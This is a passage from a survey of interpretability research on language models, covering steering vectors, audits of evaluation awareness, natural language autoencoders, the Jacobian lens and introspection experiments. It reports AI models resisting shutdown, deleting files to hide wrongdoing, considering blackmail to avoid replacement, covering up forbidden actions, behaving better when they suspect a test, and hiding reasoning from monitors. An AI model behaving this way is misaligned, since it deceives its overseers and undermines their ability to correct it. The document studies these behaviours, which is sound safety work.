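is close to the vector for "queen". (The search leaves out the three starting words, as otherwise "king" itself is often the closest.) In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues did the same with a network that generates pictures of faces. They took the code for a smiling woman, subtracted the code for a woman with a neutral expression and added the code for a neutral man, and the network drew a smiling man. Using one picture of each kind gave unstable results, so they averaged three.

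Been Kim and colleagues brought the idea to image classifiers in 2018. They found a direction for "striped" by training a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped pictures from those on random pictures. They called such a direction a concept activation vector. They then measured how often a small step in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra", and compared the result with those for directions made from random pictures to check that it was not due to chance.

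In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough to steer a language model. They subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love", and adding the difference to the model's activations made its text more loving. Later that year Nina Panickssery and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs, which cancels out accidental features of any one pair.

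Anthropic's researchers used single pairs. One consisted of the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." If h is the activation at a prompt's last token, the steering vector is

v = h(fictional) − h(real).

The sentences differ in one word, so most of what the model represents about them is the same and cancels. To make the model less inclined to treat a situation as fictional, the researchers subtract a multiple of v from the activation at every token t:

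h′ₜ = hₜ − c × v.

With invented numbers, if the two prompts give activations of (5, 3) and (2, 4), their difference v is (3, −1). Subtracting v with c = 1 changes an activation of (6, 2) to (3, 3). If c is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The subtraction is the same whether or not the model suspected a test at that token, so it may also push the model towards treating the situation as real, beyond removing any suspicion.

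### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in September 2025, describes tests with 100 artificial "honeypots". Each gives the model a chance to do something wrong, usually for its own benefit. In one, the model works for a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A scan is about to expose this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

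Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the 100 honeypot scenarios, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from its training, and that training could have taught it to behave well, to recognise tests, or both.

The researchers first compared the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its training as an assistant, much as Olah's team had proposed in 2019. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on the tests. Features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten whose activity rose most on the honeypots, but their activity hardly changed on ordinary documents. For the honeypots, the researchers had recorded activations only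 on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model by choosing each token from the scores

new + α × (new − old).

At α = 0, the model is unmodified Sonnet 4.5. At α = 1, the amplified model recognised tests more often and earlier in its response, including one test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned.

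Neither comparison shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does, so the researchers subtracted 14 directions, one at a time. Four came from contrasting prompts and ten were autoencoder features, including ones for fiction, dreams and suspicious content. Subtracting any of them made the model mention tests less often, but only some of the subtractions made it misbehave.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
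|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Most of the 14 steering directions in this audit gave misalignment rates between 0% and 5% on one set of scenarios. Researchers often summarise the result as a rise from 0% to 8%, which is close to the highest rate for any direction. The rise shows that the original 0% depended partly on something the steering removed, but the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when nobody is testing it.

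### Competing explanations for the change

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers steered along ten randomly chosen autoencoder features as a control. These reduced mentions of testing less than the deliberately chosen vectors did, and caused no misbehaviour. The random directions had the same length as the other autoencoder directions, but the vectors from contrasting prompts varied in length, so the control is less suited to them. DeepMind's team took the audit as evidence that simple contrasting prompts work better than sparse autoencoders, but part of the difference might come from the vectors' lengths, which affect how strongly they steer the model.

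Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. When the researchers subtracted one of the contrasting-prompt vectors in the maintenance-window scenario, Sonnet 4.5 finished its routine work and deleted the files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves of its own accord. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might not have thought about the ethics at all. This explanation fits another case less well. In a longer simulated task, the model had access to user data marked "do not use". With the feature for suspicious content suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so it had understood the rule.

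A third possibility is that the vectors represent more than their labels suggest. If a direction combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would remove both, and the model might misbehave because it had lost the second, even if recognising tests had never restrained it. Anthropic's researchers thought this unlikely because their prompts did not refer to good or bad behaviour, but they could not rule it out. One prompt described an assistant undergoing testing "to evaluate its behavior", which could easily carry associations with rules and scrutiny. DeepMind's team also doubted that other concepts in the vectors explained the result, but called this an important alternative to check and wondered whether some vectors represented fiction more than testing.

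The researchers also looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot, because the finished model gave too few responses that did not mention a test. Among the responses that did not mention one, the activity of the four main features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. These features seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

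Even if recognising a test does improve the model's behaviour, the reason is unclear. DeepMind's team wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers did not conclude that the model was acting strategically, since noticing a test might simply remind it of its principles. Subtracting a vector cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the model will then behave worse.

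There is also evidence that the model had genuinely improved. Even with steering, it misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without steering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, pointed to improvements on tests that looked just like ordinary use, so the model could not have known it was being tested. However, steering along some directions made the earlier snapshot misbehave more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

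Recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about the test. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggested that the difference was partly due to how the models interpreted the purpose of the tests.

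### Directions for an assistant's character

Contrasting prompts can also isolate character traits. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, automated the process. Their system starts from a short description of a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that might reveal it. The system then averages activations over responses that show the trait and subtracts the average over responses that don't. The researchers called the results persona vectors and tested them on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

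Unlike word arithmetic, persona vectors helped researchers detect and limit accidental changes in a model's character. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can cause these changes, and the shift along a persona vector tracked the change in behaviour. Subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but tended to make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it once training ended worked better. If the added vector already pushes the model towards malice, for example, training changes the weights less in that direction. The researchers could also use the vectors to flag troublesome examples before training.

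Christina Lu, working with Lindsey, began with a vaguer question about what "the Assistant" is. After a month or two of exploration, they found that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent the assistant itself. According to DeepMind's team, this gave them specific ideas to test, such as whether keeping activations high along this direction makes the model harder to trick into harmful answers without reducing its abilities.

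Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, because a representation of fear could influence its writing in the same way as a representation of French.

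### Old methods, new behaviour

These audits mostly applied older methods to new behaviour. Steering with a single pair of prompts dates from 2023, and subtracting vectors to isolate a concept dates from 2013. Sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience, and Olah's team had described the auditing game and the comparison of two networks in 2019. Sonnet 4.5's auditors used random directions as a control, much as Kim and colleagues had used random pictures.

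There were some exceptions. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire published the method for exaggerating differences between models only in 2025, and it needs models that choose tokens from a list of scores. Adding a persona vector during training to prevent a change, rather than cause one, was also more than a new application. Starting the model's answer for it and having it play the user both require a model that generates text.

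Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and act differently. According to DeepMind's team, nobody had observed this before 2025, except in minor cases where a model remarked that someone had hidden an odd sentence in a long text to see whether it would notice.

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could deliberately train models to act differently when they detect an evaluation, as *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes. Researchers can then check whether steering recovers the behaviour they trained in. This was impossible with Sonnet 4.5 because nobody knew how it would act if it were certain it wasn't being tested. Deliberately trained models help validate steering, but they could not have shown that ordinary training alone makes models act differently when they detect an evaluation.

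It is debatable whether the audit counts as an interpretability finding. DeepMind's team said it did not, because the researchers used the model's internals to control it but understood very little about how it recognises tests. That is true of the steering, but the comparison with the earlier snapshot did reveal something about what training had changed inside the model, and it suggested which features to suppress.

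### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to explain neural networks completely and would work on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. It used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its main example in arguing for this change.

Progress towards complete explanations had disappointed the team, both in its own work and in other people's. Sparse autoencoders left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do, so experiments give unclear results. The computations had also become longer. Wang and colleagues had explained how a model chooses one word, but a modern model may write pages of reasoning, use tools and respond to what they return. The team also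 thought that AGI might arrive within two to five years, so it preferred work that would produce useful results soon.

It proposed judging research by "proxy tasks", which researchers can measure now and which stand in for a larger goal they can't study directly. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, a proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model. It also advised researchers to try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. The team no longer considered toy models or GPT-2 small reliably useful to study, because their quirks may not carry over to larger models. Researchers who still used these models, as much of the work on circuits did between 2021 and 2023, would need an especially convincing reason.

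The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems and had learned that requesting the next one would cause it to be shut down. Its behavior looked like an instinct for self-preservation, but the researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models later continued to resist occasionally despite the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

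Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

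One reason was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. Another was that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

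This second reason complicates the advice from DeepMind, whose team had found models' written reasoning remarkably useful and usually read it first. If models reveal less in that reasoning, reading it, the simplest method, will fail more often, and researchers will have to rely more on activations. The laboratories agree that interpretability should deal with present problems, but Lindsey gives a stronger reason for looking inside models to solve them.

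### Objections and the case for full understanding

DeepMind's team acknowledged that proxy tasks can mislead. Its example was a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advised researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies might fail. The advice is sensible, but it gives them no way to know when a proxy has already failed.

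The Sonnet 4.5 audit contains two examples of proxies that could mislead. Researchers used honeypots as a proxy for behaviour in real use, but the results became harder to interpret once the model recognised the honeypots. They then used mentions of testing as a proxy for awareness of testing. All 14 directions reduced these mentions, which might have suggested that they worked equally well, but some left behaviour unchanged. A model may therefore stop mentioning tests without changing how it responds to them. Lindsey's team found this out by exploring freely. The team considered measurable tasks a useful final check but was wary of letting them guide the research.

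A commenter on DeepMind's proposal objected more broadly that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepted that this might be true and that some researchers should work this way, but it thought curiosity-driven research already had more researchers than its results justified. It also recommended that those who follow their curiosity stop after about two weeks and look for a way to test what they have found.

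Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The uncertainty about Sonnet 4.5 supports this point. If researchers knew the circuit that connects recognising a test to refusing to delete files, they could tell whether the model was trying to pass the test or had been reminded of its principles. Gao also disputed that progress had stalled, citing simpler and more faithful circuits, including some from a recent project that trained models with most weights set to zero.

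A reply to Gao's post questioned whether anyone could reach the goal, since AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a human mind could hold. A more modest goal would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published the same month, argues that each side is right about something but that both miss something important. It agrees with the pragmatic side that researchers need to test their ideas against real behaviour and data.

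Goodfire's work on neurons reopened the question in November 2026. From preliminary checks, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. If so, one obstacle that had discouraged researchers is smaller than they thought. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the work made some tasks look easier but did not show that researchers would soon be able to explain whole models.

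## Turning a model's internal states into text

AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions behind Goodfire's results. Researchers first automated such descriptions for neurons in image classifiers, before the language models that now write them existed.

### Labels for neurons and words for layers

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published network dissection, a way to label the neurons of an image model automatically. They gathered photographs in which people had outlined objects, materials and textures. For every neuron, a program finds the parts of each image where the neuron is strongly active and measures how well they match each outlined concept:

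score = area in both ÷ area in either.

If a neuron is active on 80 pixels, a lamp covers 100 and the two share 60, they cover 120 pixels in total, so the score for "lamp" is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. The neuron gets the label with the highest score. The program can only choose labels already in the collection, so it would probably have missed the high-low frequency detectors that surprised Olah's team.

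Evan Hernandez and colleagues removed this restriction in 2022 with a system called MILAN. They asked people to describe the image regions that most activate certain neurons, trained a captioning model on the answers, and used it to write phrases describing other neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists both projects among the early work that led to written descriptions of language models' components.

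Language models made it easier to turn internal states into text, because their last step already scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the residual stream with that token's direction. In 2020 a blogger called nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. As an invented example, suppose a model whose residual stream has two entries is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the directions are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (0.6, −0.8) for "web".

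| Layer | Activation | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (3, −1) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Last | (1, 4) | 1.0 | 4.0 | −2.6 |

The model seems to identify the animal before it works out the number of legs. The logit lens needs no labels or training, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle layers as in the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens "often brittle". They trained a correction for each layer and got more reliable predictions in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Researchers could also apply a classifier's last step to its earlier layers, but they would get only the names of its categories.

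### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried this on neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 texts along with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. To score the description, they gave it to GPT-4 without the activations and asked it to predict how active the neuron would be, from 0 to 10, on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

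Suppose a neuron responds to any year, but GPT-4 has described it as responding to years in the 1980s.

| | Born | in | 1984 | moved | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.61, and the better description "years" would score 1.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. One likely reason for the low scores is that no short phrase can describe a polysemantic neuron. The scores were also low partly because of GPT-4's descriptions, since people wrote better ones. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description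 after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

A description can score highly by predicting when a neuron is active without explaining what the neuron does. As OpenAI pointed out, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Feldhus and Kopf add that the score depends on a second opaque model, so a good score might reflect GPT-4's skill at guessing as much as the quality of the description. Some later methods, including Goodfire's, therefore change a neuron's activation and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

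### Two models and a written message

A neuron's description summarises how it behaves across many texts. To learn what a model represents at one point in one text, researchers need to describe the whole activation, and they have no correct description to compare theirs with. Several groups trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers were known from the original text. The oracles learn only from facts that researchers can label.

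*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoided labels by checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from a description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of the model under study.

The target model stays unchanged. The researchers run text through it and record an activation, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way into the model.

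The verbalizer turns h into text. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert h where a word's embedding would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It reads the description without seeing h, and a final linear step converts its own last activation into a guess, ĥ. Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|².

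For example, suppose the activation h is the direction for French from the first section, (0.6, 0.8). If the verbalizer writes "a text in a Romance language" and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.08. If the verbalizer writes "a recipe" and the reconstructor returns (0.8, −0.6), the error is 2.0. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, with the description as its input and h as the right answer. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because a choice between words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Instead, it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest errors more likely.

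This procedure does not reward text for being true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. After the initial training, the pair typically accounted for 30–40% of the variation in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

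The researchers used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggested that the model was inferring the user's native language from other cues. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An activation oracle would probably not have led them to these examples, since nobody would have thought to ask it about Russian.

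### Suspicions that the model did not write down

Auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had relied mainly on the model's own remarks to tell when it recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model decide whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a response if at least one of its descriptions did.

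Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a scenario in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one response, the model chose not to and never mentioned a test, but a text description of its internal states read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of destructive actions during coding, the method flagged suspicion of being tested in 16% of responses, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged this suspicion in 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

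Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the rates changed as expected under different conditions. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Adding a steering vector that represents being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The steering result is weaker evidence because it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a direction the researchers had added.

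The percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised the percentages. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the NLA descriptions for fewer responses than in the model's written remarks, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from those remarks. The descriptions also sometimes named SWE-bench, which may show only that the model recognised a familiar format, not that it suspected a trap.

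### An auditor that is also a language model

In 2023 OpenAI said it eventually wanted models to form and test hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do this by investigating a model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game that had a hidden objective of exploiting reward models' mistakes. The agent could question the model, inspect its activations with various tools, revise hypotheses and submit a report. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the original game, so it couldn't give the answer from memory.

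A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew these mistakes were a documented phenomenon. Agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations and found a reference to known biases in reward models.

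An NLA also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. But agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study of reward models, did better. They searched for "reward model", found the study almost at once and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the fault to be there.

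The result without training data is more important, because a real fault may not come from a document that describes it. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had built a similar agent, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if the autoencoder had trained on the documents about reward models. The NLA's training texts did not include those documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. An NLA trained on a later layer produced no text about reward models, so an auditor could choose the wrong layer and find nothing. The agent using the NLA also found the hidden objective in at most 15% of investigations.

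### Could the descriptions be invented?

A verbalizer is a capable language model that has learned to write plausible accounts of what another model is thinking, so it might infer or invent things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe has less opportunity to do this because it only computes a weighted sum. The verbalizer's preparatory training makes this concern more serious, because it uses another model's guesses about what a language model would think.

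NLA descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text. For the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. To study such errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text from the descriptions and check them. General claims, such as that a passage concerned Korean dynastic history, were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

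The team also tested whether the verbalizer encoded information in its choice or order of words rather than in the meaning of the text. Rewriting the text would have destroyed such a code, but paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

These checks concern the input text and the wording, so they can't show whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true. Editing a description and testing the effect on the target model gives better evidence. In the description for the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. Opus 4.6 then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

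In another case, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common. This edit is more convincing than the rhyme edit because the new description didn't contain the new answer. However, the model's behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. They advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them with another method.

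NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for a version on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and each activation requires about 500 tokens of text.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Anthropic's researchers published a cheaper method that returns single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected the logit lens for the way representations change between layers. For each layer ℓ they calculated a matrix,

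J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

which gives the effect of a tiny change in the stream at token t on the last layer's stream at the same token and at later ones, t′. They averaged over a thousand texts, because in any single text the effect depends on how the model happens to be using a concept there. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J and then applies the model's usual last step. If J changes nothing, the result is the logit lens.

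Suppose the middle layers of the model in the spider example store the two entries in the opposite order, so that (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). The logit lens would then wrongly give "eight" the highest score. A matrix J that swaps the entries restores (3, −1), so "spider" gets the highest score again. The tuned lens also corrects each layer, but it is trained to predict the final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate step.

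Gurnee and colleagues tried the spider question on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for Haiku 4.5.

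Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" had just contained some of the direction for "eight", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also gave 21, 42 and 49 in that order through successive layers of Opus 4.5.

### A workspace inside the model?

The researchers compared these word directions to the global workspace, an idea from a theory of how the brain works. In this theory, many specialised processes run outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which people do without noticing, with planning a trip to the shops, which they do consciously.

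About 25 word directions were active at a time in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. They accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activations but had a disproportionately large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers.

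Some of the model's other processing did not depend on these directions. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

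Anthropic asked for outside comments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, found several close similarities with the human workspace. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and reports reproducing the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author is less sure about the finer details and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the check against hidden answers may be less clear in other models.

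A transformer differs from a brain in obvious ways. Information passes through its layers once for each token, while the theory relies on signals that loop back. The word directions also affect how models write about experience. Removing some of them made Claude's accounts of its own "stream of consciousness" sound detached and mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of a person waiting for bad news. The directions therefore seem to help the model write about experience in general, which isn't evidence that the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues took no position on whether it does.

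The lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise. Other researchers reduced the noise with the R-lens, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from the study of image classifiers. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, which Kola Ayonrinde developed with Lindsey. It also uses this method, but groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readings. In Anthropic's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

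### Asking the model directly

None of these methods rely on what a model writes about itself, because such accounts can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 in an addition problem, but its attribution graph showed no such procedure. A model's reports may still sometimes depend on its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that tested this by changing a model's internal states and asking the model about them.

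Jack Lindsey made steering vectors for known concepts, for example by subtracting a model's activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a prompt in capital letters. He told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. He added a vector in only some trials. When he added the vector for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

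Lindsey required that such a report be accurate, depend on the internal state, and come before the model could have inferred the concept from its own writing. A model steered towards the sea may eventually infer this from how often it mentions the sea, but anyone reading the text could do the same. He also required that the model represent the fact that it has the thought, and not just be more likely to say the word. He had only indirect evidence that this last requirement was met. Asking "do you notice anything unusual?" helps, because being more likely to say "shouting" does not by itself lead a model to answer "yes".

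At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often. Lindsey stressed that the models usually failed and that they may have made up the other details in their responses, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident, but when he added a vector for bread to the activations before that word, the model said it was intentional. It was apparently checking its earlier activations as well as the text.

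Later work has confirmed that models can detect injections but raised doubts about what they detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open-weight models. The models often detected an injection without identifying it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name it correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained role as an assistant, so training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to bring out most of the ability.

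Work on the Jacobian lens offers a partial explanation for the guesses. Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing, but they began Sonnet 4.5's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already given while the model was reading the question. When they injected the direction for "lightning" during that reading, the model named lightning instead. It may therefore name whichever word is most active, whether or not someone injected it. But the experiment did not test whether the model can detect an injection, which may well be a separate ability from naming one.

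*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts. The model correctly named "volcano", which was not in the training examples. Researchers can evidently train at least part of this behaviour into a small model, so a high score need not mean that a model has developed general self-knowledge.

### Which methods needed a capable language model

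Labelling neurons did not require a language model, as network dissection had shown by 2017. GPT-4 replaced the fixed list of concepts and the purpose-built captioning model. Weaker models scored lower on the same task, so the quality of the descriptions depended on the model's ability. The lenses need only a model that outputs words, and the mathematics of the Jacobian lens is much older than transformers. Gurnee and colleagues found that even the logit lens, which dates from 2020, captures much of the workspace. Researchers could therefore have used it to see part of the workspace once they had a model that worked through several steps without writing them out.

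Autoencoders date from the 1980s, but an NLA passes its information through readable prose, so it needs one network that can write the prose and another that can interpret it. The auditing agent needs a more capable model still, because it has to plan an investigation and decide what to try next. Introspection experiments also depend on language models, because researchers can easily add a vector to an image classifier but can't ask it what has changed.

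## Which findings needed the largest models, and who could study them

Lindsey could add a vector for "bread" to a Claude model's activations because he worked at Anthropic. Outsiders could ask the same model whether it had meant to write "bread", but could not change its activations first. To repeat the experiment, they needed a model whose activations they could change and that was capable enough to show the same behaviour.

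### Three levels of access

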